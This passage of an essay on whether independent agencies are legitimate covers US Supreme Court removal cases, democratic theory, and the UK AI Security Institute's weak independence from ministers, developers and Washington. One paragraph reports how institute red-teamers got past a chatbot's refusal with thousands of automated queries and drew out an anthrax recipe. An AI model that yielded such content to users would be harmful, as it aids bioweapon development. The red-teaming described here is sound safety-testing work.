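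Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about what would follow. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers to make law and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected no president to control them. Now one person would control them all. A company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but it might not also survive a hostile new rule from another and a prosecution by a third. Congress could not easily take the powers back, because a president can veto the attempt and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Electoral accountability is good, he wrote, but "it cannot be the only thing". He wanted judges to stop Congress from handing over its lawmaking power, which would revive something close to Locke's ban.

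### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accepted that officials should be responsive to an elected president but denied that the Constitution puts this above continuity, impartiality and fair administration. The text mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, which it leaves to Congress, along with the creation of offices. Hamilton strongly supported having a single president, yet he wrote that removing an officer would require the Senate's consent, so he evidently thought a single president was compatible with limits on the power to dismiss.

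Unlike Roberts, Sotomayor read the debates of 1789 as an argument about whether the president needed the Senate's agreement to remove a department head. None of the bills Congress considered said that it could never limit the reasons for removal. Roberts replied that the two questions were the same, since Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives to the president. But Sotomayor could cite scholars broadly sympathetic to Roberts's view who agree that the first Congress left the matter open. She also pointed to a commission that the same Congress created to manage the national debt. Two of its five members were the vice president and the chief justice, and no president could dismiss either from his main post. Roberts answered that the president could have taken both off the commission. The record is too mixed to settle the question, so the majority's case depends mostly on its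 argument about the structure of government.

From 1887, when it created a railway commission, Congress set up dozens of agencies whose heads the president could remove only for stated reasons. More than a dozen presidents accepted this. Sotomayor argued that they still had considerable influence, because a president usually names an agency's chair and can shape its policy through the budget. The FTC's priorities had changed from one administration to the next under the old law. The facts of the case support her. By March 2025 Trump had already chosen a new chair, and the previous chair's resignation had given him a third seat to fill. His party would have had a majority once the Senate confirmed his nominee. The dismissals ended a temporary deadlock, but their lasting effect was to leave the commission without the opposition members for whom the party limit had reserved seats.

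Sotomayor also feared for lower-ranking officials. If everyone who holds executive power must depend on the president, the same reasoning could extend to junior officers and perhaps to career civil servants. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The majority did not decide that question. A president who could dismiss an expert body's scientists as well as its commissioners could put pressure on the analysis itself, and voters would then find it harder to judge the decisions he based on it.

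Sotomayor's most fundamental objection also appealed to democracy. She argued that elected legislators and presidents had chosen to create independent commissions, and six unelected judges had taken that choice away. Roberts answered that a popular practice can still be unconstitutional. If Congress could protect the FTC, he said, it could also protect the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department, until the president controlled little of the government he was elected to run. Sotomayor replied that this had not happened in nearly a century, and that judges could intervene if it did.

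### An exception for the central bank

On the same day, the Court protected a different official, Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to remove from the board of the Federal Reserve in August 2025. She was the first governor a president had tried to fire in the bank's 111 years, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). A federal housing official had accused her of misdescribing two properties to get cheaper mortgages, according to Smith (2026) in *Supreme Court Cooked Trump's Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook*. Trump treated the allegation as sufficient cause. A trial judge thought it probably was not, because it concerned conduct before she took office, as Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook* reports.

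The justices ruled five to four for Cook. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* reports that they held that the legal protection for governors is constitutional, and that a president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing her. Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that the Court had not decided whether Trump could eventually fire her, according to Roll Call.

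Roberts's explanation for treating the two bodies differently was largely historical. In *Slaughter* he noted that the Federal Reserve may follow in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816. Both influenced monetary policy, and neither was under full presidential control. Private shareholders chose the First Bank's directors, and only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors were removable. The Court had relied on the same history in a 2025 order that called the Federal Reserve "uniquely structured" and "quasi-private", as Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) recounts. Kagan replied at the time that the Federal Reserve's independence had the same constitutional basis as other agencies'.

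Kagan seems to be right under the test the majority applied to the FTC. The Federal Reserve writes rules for banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. If using such powers makes an officer the president's subordinate, the institution's age should make no difference. Voters have been unable to trace this power since 1791, and the passage of time does not make it easier. A more principled defence would be that setting interest rates is closer to a large bank's lending or trading, and is not law enforcement at all. This would protect monetary policy and leave bank supervision under the president's control. However, the same governors do both jobs, and nobody could dismiss a governor from the supervisory role alone.

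Roberts also argued from results, recalling that the country suffered "ruinous financial panics" after it last gave up an independent bank, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. He wrote that the founders understood that even a suspicion of political meddling with money could be disastrous. This is the argument from credible commitment, and it states a principle that is not confined to money. Majone also applied it to utilities, and Sotomayor asked why only the central bank should benefit. Anyone who accepts the argument has given up the claim that power is legitimate only when voters can remove whoever holds it.

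The exception therefore rests on history, and the principle behind it contradicts the rule. Its support is narrow, since only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases. Two other positions are more consistent. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that any protection for Cook was unconstitutional, which even the Trump administration had not argued. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would have upheld the protection for both women.

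### Voters as the source of authority

A second version of the case for control rests on the premise that all public authority comes from the people, and does not depend on American law. On this view, no arrangement should put a contested choice beyond the people's reach, whether by assigning it to a central bank or a court or by fixing it in a treaty.

The Irish political scientist Peter Mair made the historical case in *Ruling the Void* (2013). He argued that citizens across western Europe had drifted away from political parties while party leaders retreated into the institutions of the state. In his account, leaders also moved more and more decisions to places where elections could not affect them, above all to the European Union. Mair warned that people who cannot oppose a policy within a political system, as democracy normally allows, may turn against the system itself. On this argument,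 making bodies independent can damage the public acceptance they rely on, although other causes, such as economic hardship, could produce the same hostility.

In *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016), Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, traced through Bodin, Hobbes and Rousseau the idea that a people can be sovereign without governing. They may leave daily business to others for long periods, as a king may sleep while his ministers work, provided they can still change the arrangement. This account supplies a more exact test, under which delegation is harmless unless a majority would find it very hard to reverse. An agency based on an ordinary law passes fairly well, while the ECB does badly because a treaty protects it.

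The test also counts against *Slaughter*. Before the ruling, voters could elect a Congress and a president who would either keep independent commissions or abolish them. Now Americans who want an independent FTC would have to amend the Constitution or wait for the Court to change its mind. The ruling gives the elected president more control over the agencies but the electorate less control over the form of its government. Roberts would answer that the people made this choice when they ratified the Constitution. But no living voter took part in that decision, and an amendment needs the agreement of three-quarters of the states.

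In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont calls deference "blind" when people have to accept decisions that they can neither assess nor influence. A citizen cannot opt out of a public rule the way a patient can get a second opinion or change doctors. If she has no influence over the people who made the rule, nothing assures her that their aims match her own. Lafont still accepts some kinds of delegation. She defends the power of courts to review legislation, partly because a citizen can use it to make officials justify a law to her. Her argument is therefore a good reason to reject unchecked expert rule, but it does not show that politicians must be able to dismiss the experts, since an effective right to challenge the experts might be enough.

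### The European Court's answer

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the same objection in *Commission v Germany* (case C-518/07) and reached nearly the opposite result. A 1995 EU directive required the authorities that enforce data protection law to act "with complete independence". In Germany, state governments supervised the authorities that checked private companies. Germany argued that the directive required independence only from those companies. It added that democracy requires officials to take instructions from a government that answers to parliament, an argument very close to Madison's chain of dependence.

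In March 2010 the judges rejected both arguments. They held that the risk of political influence was enough to breach the directive, even if no minister had ever interfered. Officials who know that a government can overrule them may adjust their decisions in advance. A state government might also have its own interests, for example if it had a contract with the company under investigation or if its tax office wanted the company's data.

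The judges held that a democracy may have public authorities outside the ordinary ministerial hierarchy. These authorities must still obey the law, and courts can review their actions. Parliament can define their powers, parliament or the government can appoint their leaders, and the law can require the authorities to report to parliament. These arrangements let elected leaders influence an authority's general task but keep them out of its individual cases.

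The two courts were interpreting different texts, so neither ruling refutes the other. The European judges had a law that required independence and asked whether democracy forbade it, while Roberts read the Constitution as requiring control. The agencies' tasks also differ. A data protection authority applies fairly detailed rights to particular complaints, much as a court does, while the FTC has to decide what "unfair" means for a whole economy. The European solution suits the first task better than the second, because reports to parliament and judicial review can reveal a bad decision but do not let voters change a lawful policy they simply dislike. Tuck's objection also applies, because a German majority that wanted ministers back in charge could not have repealed the directive on its own.

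### How much removal at will can do

Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He supported this strong claim about voters with eighteenth-century reasoning and no evidence about modern elections. Americans vote for a president once every four years, and use that single vote to judge everything from wars to petrol prices. They cannot use it to reject an FTC rule and keep the rest of the government's programme. A president in his second term, as Trump was when he dismissed Slaughter, cannot stand again, so voters can punish only his party.

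The influence a president gains from removal at will may also be hard to see. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires hearing officials' explanations, but a president who can dismiss them for any reason need not do so first. The power often works without a dismissal. A commissioner who fears for her job might drop an investigation into a friend of the president without being ordered to, and the public would not hear about it. Hamilton wanted a single chief so that faults would be easy to trace, which is harder when the threat is unspoken.

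Defenders of control can fairly reply that a blunt form of control is better than none. Under the old law, voters had no direct way to correct a commissioner who disagreed with them but had done nothing wrong. Under the new rule, the president cannot excuse a bad decision by saying that the agency was outside his control. He is responsible for the abandoned investigation whether or not anyone finds out about a telephone call. Control can also exist alongside other checks. The ruling struck down only the limit on removal, so the FTC must still give reasons for its rules and defend them in court.

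This reply works better for general policy than for individual cases. When the FTC writes a rule on employment contracts, the rule is public, everyone can attribute it to the president, and a successor can change it. Outsiders seldom learn why the FTC chose not to sue a particular company, and Gorsuch and Sotomayor both feared favouritism in such enforcement decisions. An elected leader could have the final word on policy without this danger if the law required him to publish his instructions in writing, much as Germany's merger procedure does. *Slaughter* gives the president the power to dismiss but does not require him to explain how he uses it.

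## The case for legitimacy through fair and open procedure

A regulator might drop an investigation into a large company to please the president, or because the regulator's head hopes for a job with the company. Defenders of fair and open procedure object to both because the company receives a favour, and its customers and rivals can neither find out why nor challenge the decision.

On this view, an unelected body earns its authority by treating people impartially, giving its reasons and letting those it affects contest its decisions. Schmidt thought good procedure could not make up for a lack of participation. But other theorists regard a power that citizens can effectively challenge as democratic in its own right.

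### Why a majority is not enough

In *Democracy as Impartiality*, the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon (2010) argued that the usual theory of elections rests on two fictions. One is that the voters who chose a government speak for the whole people. The other is that their choice on a single day justifies what the government does for years afterwards. He accepted majority rule as a workable way of choosing, but thought it needed support from institutions that no party or interest could take over.

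Rosanvallon, in *The Decentering of Democracies*, the introduction to his 2011 book *Democratic Legitimacy*, names three further sources of legitimacy. Impartiality comes from keeping distance from every particular interest, and he associates it with independent regulators and oversight bodies. Reflexivity comes from re-examining a decision from viewpoints other than the current majority's, as a constitutional court does when it reviews a law. Proximity comes from paying attention to people's particular situations. Citizens expect it of everyone who governs, though no single institution provides it, and they care at least as much about how officials behave as about what officials decide. A food regulator that wants to close a small dairy would show impartiality by holding it to the same standard as a large one, reflexivity by letting a second panel re-examine the evidence, and proximity by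 visiting the owner to hear how the dairy works.

Rosanvallon distinguished independence from impartiality. A law can make officials independent by protecting them from dismissal, but they may still favour one side. Impartiality is a quality of conduct, so a body has to keep demonstrating it. Rosanvallon wanted procedural tests, which check whether a body follows its own rules, argues rigorously and opens its work to the public. He also wanted review tests, which require it to re-examine its past actions. Some American agencies have a public counsel, who speaks for users at hearings, and legally trained hearing examiners, whose job includes reminding the agency of its duty to be impartial. Rosanvallon considered a body's procedures a more important source of legitimacy than the effectiveness of its decisions, whereas Majone and Tucker justify delegation mainly by the better results it should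 bring.

This kind of legitimacy is easy to lose. A regulator with a ruined reputation may be unable to carry on, whereas an unpopular government can stay in office until its term ends. In 1989 France replaced its broadcasting regulator after only three years of controversy and a scandal. But a regulator may treat everyone fairly and still lose public trust because a company it fined campaigns against it. It has then lost acceptance, but its power is no less rightful than before. Rosanvallon therefore goes too far in holding that an institution is impartial only if it can make its impartiality evident to everyone.

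### Freedom under a power that people can contest

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit reached a similar position from an argument about freedom. In the republican tradition that he revived, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. A servant with a kind master still has to keep him in a good mood. The state can also interfere in people's lives, and elections protect them only partially, because a majority may treat a minority much as a master treats a servant. Pettit therefore argued in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) that democracy needs contestation as well as elections. He observed that few people would call a country democratic if it held faultless elections but had no viable opposition or independent courts.

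People can have a right to contest a decision without having the power to block it. A factory owner can lose her appeal against a pollution limit and remain free in Pettit's sense, provided that someone with no stake in the matter heard her and decided on grounds she could recognise as relevant. She would not be free in this sense if the limit depended on an official's mood.

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, used this idea to defend taking some decisions out of politicians' hands. He began with electoral boundaries, where politicians would be judges in their own cause, and then turned to criminal sentencing. Suppose a country uses community service instead of prison for many offences, and crime stays low. Sooner or later, someone spared prison will commit a horrible crime, and a politician can win votes by demanding harsher sentences, whatever the overall crime rate. Pettit's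 example was the 1988 American presidential election, in which Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, came under attack for a crime that a prisoner committed while on leave, although the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. Pettit proposed that a commission of experts and members of the public set sentencing guidelines, with parliament keeping arm's-length control.

Whether such a commission is undemocratic depends on what democracy is for. If its purpose is to carry out the people's collective will, giving power to unelected members makes a country less democratic. Pettit preferred to see democracy as a way for the people to control government so that it acts only on considerations everyone can accept as relevant to public policy. These include the hardship a plan would cause people in rural areas, but not a party's wish to please voters in a marginal seat.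 On this view, a commission that must justify itself by such considerations can make a country more democratic.

Pettit went further than Tucker, who would not let an independent agency make big choices about a society's values. Pettit's sentencing commission would make such choices constantly, as would the similar bodies he suggested for prostitution and drugs. He described the demand for harsher sentences as popular passion, but many citizens sincerely believe that a serious crime deserves a severe punishment whatever its effect on crime rates. A commission that weighs only total costs and benefits has already rejected that belief. This is a serious weakness, because people who disagree about a policy often disagree about which reasons are relevant to it.

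In *The Accountability of Expertise* (2021), the Norwegian political scientist Erik Eriksen applied the idea of public reasons to expert bodies. He argues that experts may rightly hold power as long as they can justify how they use it, with reasons that others can examine and that citizens in general could accept. Majone also valued the duty to give reasons, but mainly as a way to keep regulators to their task, whereas Eriksen sees the justification itself as the source of much of their legitimacy. In *Non-Majoritarian Regulators in Democratic Systems*, Cseres (2026) draws on Eriksen for the related idea that delegation creates a new separation of powers, which helps citizens and their representatives monitor those who govern.

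### Turning the ideas into machinery

| Device | How it works | What it is meant to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | The body publishes a draft rule, invites comments from anyone and answers the main objections | A chance to contest a rule before it takes effect |
| Published reasons | The body explains its evidence and its choice in writing | Public justification |
| Right of appeal | A person whom the decision affects can ask a court or tribunal to re-examine it | Contestation and reflexivity |
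| Balanced board | Members with different backgrounds decide by vote | Impartiality |
| Citizens' panel | Ordinary people study a question and give their opinion | Proximity, and a view from outside the profession |

Rosanvallon gave particular weight to boards, which usually have five to ten members. A member who cannot be removed and serves a strictly limited term can act on what he called an "obligation of ingratitude" towards whoever appointed her. Two common ways to make a board impartial are to choose people without ties to any interest, or to accept that members have loyalties and balance them, as Congress did when it limited each party to three seats on the FTC.

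He also saw an advantage in private discussion, because members can change their minds without losing face. That is in tension with the demand for openness. A board can reduce this tension by publishing its evidence and reasons while keeping its discussions confidential, but outsiders then have to trust that the published reasons were the real ones.

Pettit recommended one form of citizens' panel, the deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers draw a random sample of perhaps 300 people, give them information and time for discussion, and then ask for their opinions. Pettit thought it especially useful for deciding where to put airports, roads and prisons, because the residents nearest a proposed site usually organise more effectively than the many people who would gain a little from it.

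### A competition case from complaint to court

Cseres, a specialist in competition law, describes how these devices work at Europe's competition authorities. To see how they fit together, suppose a consumer association believes that two pharmacy chains have secretly agreed to stay out of each other's towns so that both can charge more.

The association starts by filing a complaint, and most national laws require it to show a "legally relevant interest". Even then, the authority may reject the complaint, because it has wide discretion over which cases to prioritize and tends to apply internal criteria such as efficiency and consumer welfare. A 2019 EU directive confirmed that authorities can reject low-priority complaints but did little to make their use of this power more transparent. A decision not to open a case may therefore be the hardest to contest, although it can matter as much to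 customers as any ruling.

Britain has a partial remedy in the "super-complaint". The government designates consumer bodies that can represent large groups of people, and when one of them complains, the authority must look into the matter and publish its response by a short deadline. These bodies can do research that no individual customer could afford.

Once a competition authority reaches a provisional view on a case, third parties can point out errors, and the authority has a reason to listen because a serious mistake could make its final decision unlawful. In merger cases, it may consult more widely. When 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) held an extensive public consultation, in which consumer groups could raise concerns about media diversity and choice. The CMA advised on that merger, but a minister made the final decision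 because the merger raised a question of public interest beyond competition. From 2013, the CMA also had a standing panel of consumer experts, which it restructured in 2020. According to Cseres, the panel played a key role in some decisions in sensitive markets, such as funeral services.

The authority then fines the two chains and publishes its reasons, and the chains go to court. Judges check whether the decision was lawful, but not whether the authority devotes enough effort to small towns or whether its general approach serves the public. Parliament is responsible for those questions, but Cseres finds that its oversight through annual reports and audits is generally weak.

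She thinks European authorities deal mainly with businesses, courts and other regulators, and have become too remote from everyone else. She wants regular participation instead of occasional consultations. One model is "tripartism", a proposal by the regulatory scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite to bring public interest groups into the relationship between regulator and firm. The groups would receive the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and sometimes have the right to sue. A company that wanted to capture the regulator would then have to win over the groups as well.

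Cseres also argues that competition authorities can protect representative democracy. A company that dominates the news or an online market can turn its wealth into political influence, so limiting its market power helps keep public debate open. An independent authority can refuse to favour a government's friends. In the *Sped-Pro* case of 2022, which concerned Poland's competition authority, the EU's General Court linked effective enforcement of competition law to the independence of those who enforce it.

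Her two proposals are in tension, however. She accepts that an authority with an economic mandate risks being accused of exceeding its powers if it openly weighs political values. If a citizens' panel objects that a merger would give one family too much influence over elections, the authority must either set the objection aside or go beyond its mandate. A legislature can avoid the problem by widening the mandate or, as in the Sky case, by giving the wider question to a minister, but both solutions depend on elected politicians.

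### Who takes part

Open procedures attract people who have the time and money to use them. A rule might save ten million customers five euros a year each and cost five companies ten million euros a year each. The total gain would equal the total loss, but few customers would spend an evening on a consultation document to save five euros, while the companies would hire lawyers.

The best evidence on participation at independent regulators comes from Adriejan van Veen's study of four Dutch authorities, which Bovens and Schillemans summarise. Up to a third of the appointed board members had worked in the field their authority regulated, and all of them came from companies and other providers rather than consumer or patient organisations. All four authorities consulted the interests they affected, but consumers and patients were consistently under-represented in those consultations as well.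 Some authorities tried to compensate with surveys and consumer panels. Four regulators in one country are too few to show how common the pattern is, though Cseres reports the same tendency in consultations more generally.

Defenders of procedure can reply that business also lobbies ministers and legislators, often in private. Spitz (2023), in *On the concept of a non-electoral democracy*, notes an argument that unelected bodies may sometimes protect the majority from well-organised minorities. Random selection also helps, since an invitation to a citizens' panel does not depend on who can afford a lobbyist. These replies show that better procedures are possible, but Cseres's examples do not establish how often such procedures change a decision. Cseres also concedes that participation can make decisions slower and less credible, which would weaken Majone's main reason for having an independent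 body.

### What a challenger needs to know

Nobody can contest a decision without knowing about it. The pharmacy customers may never suspect an agreement, and if the authority quietly rejects the association's complaint, they will not learn that there was anything to challenge. Even published reasons may run to hundreds of pages of economics. (Secrecy makes the difficulty far worse, because then even specialists outside the body cannot examine the evidence.)

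Consumer associations, journalists and rival companies can scrutinise and contest a decision even if most citizens never read the file, and an official who expects scrutiny from any of these groups has a reason to be careful. But the protection is uneven, because a rival company will challenge decisions that hurt its profits, and these are only sometimes the ones that hurt customers. Where no organised group has an interest in a decision, the right to contest it may have no practical effect.

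### Who authorised the power

Fair procedure can justify how a body uses its power, but it cannot show that the body should have that power. If a group of economists set up a tribunal to control rents, landlords would have no duty to obey it, because nobody gave the economists power over rents. This would be true even if the tribunal heard landlords and tenants fairly, published excellent reasons for its decisions and allowed appeals.

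Rosanvallon accepted that independent authorities have a "derivative legitimacy" from the laws that create them, and he wanted parliaments to examine nominations to their boards. Pettit's commissions remain under parliament's ultimate control. Their case is therefore strongest when fair and open procedure supplements elected government. For example, an elected legislature can create a rent tribunal, but its vote does not entitle the tribunal to be biased or keep its reasons secret.

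Fair and open procedure would not satisfy the critics of unelected power whom Spitz describes. They argue that elections are essential to justice, because unelected institutions tend to favour markets over social equality. They also think elections help people to reason about policy, since a campaign makes citizens compare the options and the arguments for each. The claim about markets draws on the European Union, whose treaties committed it to a common market, so it may not hold for every expert body. The point about comparing options is harder to answer, because an appeal or a consultation usually begins with something officials have already proposed. Citizens can use it to stop or improve a bad rule, but rarely to put a different programme on the agenda.

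Defenders of control also want final responsibility to rest in one place, such as with Roberts's president or Tuck's sovereign people. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, rejects the assumption that sovereignty must belong to one part of the state. He likens people who assume this to a visitor who has toured the colleges of Oxford and then asks to see the university. In his account the sovereign is the whole system, including voters, legislators, courts, and bodies such as central banks and electoral commissions. He traces this ideal back to the Roman Republic, where a citizen could appeal against an official to one of ten tribunes. The Oxford comparison answers the claim that divided power leaves a state without a sovereign, but it does not show whom voters should blame when the parts of the system disagree and nothing happens.

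The three views lead to different responses to a lawful, carefully reasoned but unpopular rule. Roberts would let the president replace the officials who wrote it. Majone would leave the rule in place unless elected leaders openly overrode it. A defender of fair procedure would ask opponents for an argument against the rule, and would not accept its unpopularity as one. Parliament could still change the law under which the officials made the rule.

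## National AI evaluation institutes and who controls them

Central banks, competition authorities and trade commissions work under laws that set their tasks and limits. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-known public body for testing advanced AI models, was not created by an act of Parliament, and no statute sets out what it must do, whom it must inform or when ministers may replace its director.

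Rishi Sunak decided to create the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) while he was prime minister. In 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and he recalled them telling him that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them, The Indian Express reports. That November he announced the institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. He has since argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should evaluate their systems. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, tasked the institute with gathering evidence on the most advanced systems, because governments could not make good policy for a technology they did not understand.

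### What the institutes can do

AISI's staff spend much of their time trying to make AI models misbehave. In a session that The Indian Express describes, four of them tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to bombard it with thousands of automated questions, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to repair the safeguards and reports back. According to an article from CEPA, an American think tank, testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users to develop biological weapons, and the company fixed them all before release. (The article's author held a Google policy fellowship, and AISI tests Google's models, so its praise for the institute calls for some caution.)

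OpenAI made those repairs voluntarily. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and, as Eastern Eye explains, does not approve or ban them. Suppose its testers concluded that a new model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. They could warn the developer, brief ministers and the security services, and publish a report, but AISI could not stop the developer from releasing the model. Britain also lacks a comprehensive AI law that another regulator could use, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out.

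The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department and is much smaller. The Indian Express puts the British government's total backing for AISI at £360 million, while Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports a £240 million grant in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. Even on the lower figures, AISI's annual budget is almost nine times CAISI's. The European Union's AI Office is a different kind of organisation, a part of the European Commission that enforces a law.

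| | AISI (United Kingdom) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Prime minister's decision of 2023, without a statute | Commerce Department decision of 2023; renamed in June 2025 | Commission decision and the AI Act, both of 2024 |
| Parent body | The science department, then the Cabinet Office under a decision of July 2026 | Commerce Department | European Commission |
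| Money and staff | About £66 million a year (Mint); roughly 100 staff (The Indian Express) | About $10 million in 2026 (The Indian Express) | A share of the Commission's budget; more than 100 staff |
| Powers over developers | None; it tests by voluntary agreement | None of its own; it tests by voluntary agreement | Through the Commission: demanding information, testing models, requiring withdrawal, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
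| Who can dismiss the head | The government; no statute protects the post | The Commerce Secretary | The Commission, under its staff rules |

The AI Act gives the Commission authority over providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and the AI Office exercises that authority. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that withholds information or refuses access to a model, whereas a developer that refuses AISI access faces no penalty.

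About a dozen other countries have their own institutes. Australia opened one in 2026, after AISI's chief technology officer visited its leaders. Few governments have given such a body the powers of a medicines regulator.

### Dependence on ministers

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out a narrower scope in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

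Sunak had promised a wider remit, wanting the institute to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). The AI Safety Institute's early description of its methods included work on societal impacts, led by an Oxford professor of neuroscience. Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that security had been its focus from the start. On 24 February Kyle made a written statement to the House of Commons, which a minister repeated in the Lords (UK Parliament, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He explained that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. Kyle also promised to keep both Houses up to date in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (*Letter AI Security Institute*).

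The practical effect of the change is hard to measure. AISI did not abandon social questions altogether. It went on to publish a study in 2025 which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and it still works on the manipulation of human behaviour. Kyle may have removed a subject or merely described priorities that the staff already had. Either way, the decision was his, and he could redefine AISI's field in a speech. By contrast, Congress would have to amend a statute to take consumer fraud away from the Federal Trade Commission.

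Defenders of control by elected leaders would see nothing wrong with this, because choosing to spend public money on studying the risk of bioweapons and not on biased hiring software is a judgement about values, and voters could remove the government that made it. Majone also wanted elected leaders to set a body's goals, but through a binding mandate. Kyle's announcement was not binding, so the next minister could just as easily restore bias to the list or remove cyberattacks. Defenders of fair procedure would object because people who thought bias was a serious risk had no hearing before the decision.

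Ministers also moved the institute in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science department and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the task of getting the civil service to use more AI, so one department now promotes the technology and controls the body that looks for its dangers. The old department had a similar conflict of interest, since it announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day that it renamed the institute.

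None of this shows that a minister has ever told AISI what to find. Gilardi and Maggetti found that a body can be freer in practice than on paper, and Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that "freedom to operate" was one cause of its success. But ministers granted that freedom and can withdraw it without asking Parliament.

### Dependence on developers

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. This has worked well at times. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it, and published its findings six days later. Its testers also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need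 about 20 hours. But the companies do not tell AISI how they train and build their best models, so its researchers must judge them largely by their behaviour.

An institute that needs companies' permission to test their models has a reason not to offend them. If the institute might lose access to the next model over a harsh report, an honest official could soften the wording without being asked. AISI's record is somewhat reassuring, because it has publicly reported major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. But a company may not mind a report that its model is alarmingly good at hacking, since that is also evidence that the model is powerful. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot compare what it published with what it found.

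Many AISI staff have ties to the industry, having come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, usually for less money. AISI could hardly do its work without people who know how such models behave. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining and missed a large gain as the company's value later rose from about $4 billion towards $900 billion. The sale dealt with his shares but could not settle the wider "revolving door" question of whether people who may want to return to the industry can judge it severely.

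Parliament could reduce the dependence on developers by making access compulsory. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in summer 2026 that the government could regulate advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough (LBC, *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*). In October he announced that the government would look at the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

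### Dependence on Washington

Nearly all the companies that AISI most needs to work with are American. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its position looked less secure in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on the 1st and left AISI out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this exclusion as a first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee that nobody outside the United States had the model, but added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

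On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment,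 and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately replied.

Anonymous sources in both governments confirmed the request, so it very probably took place. Its effects are less certain. The White House reportedly asked to go first and did not ask for a permanent ban, which would be consistent with AISI having tested GPT-6 Astra. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1, but the company gave no public explanation. Even a delay could do harm, because testers who receive a model after its release cannot help the developer fix it beforehand.

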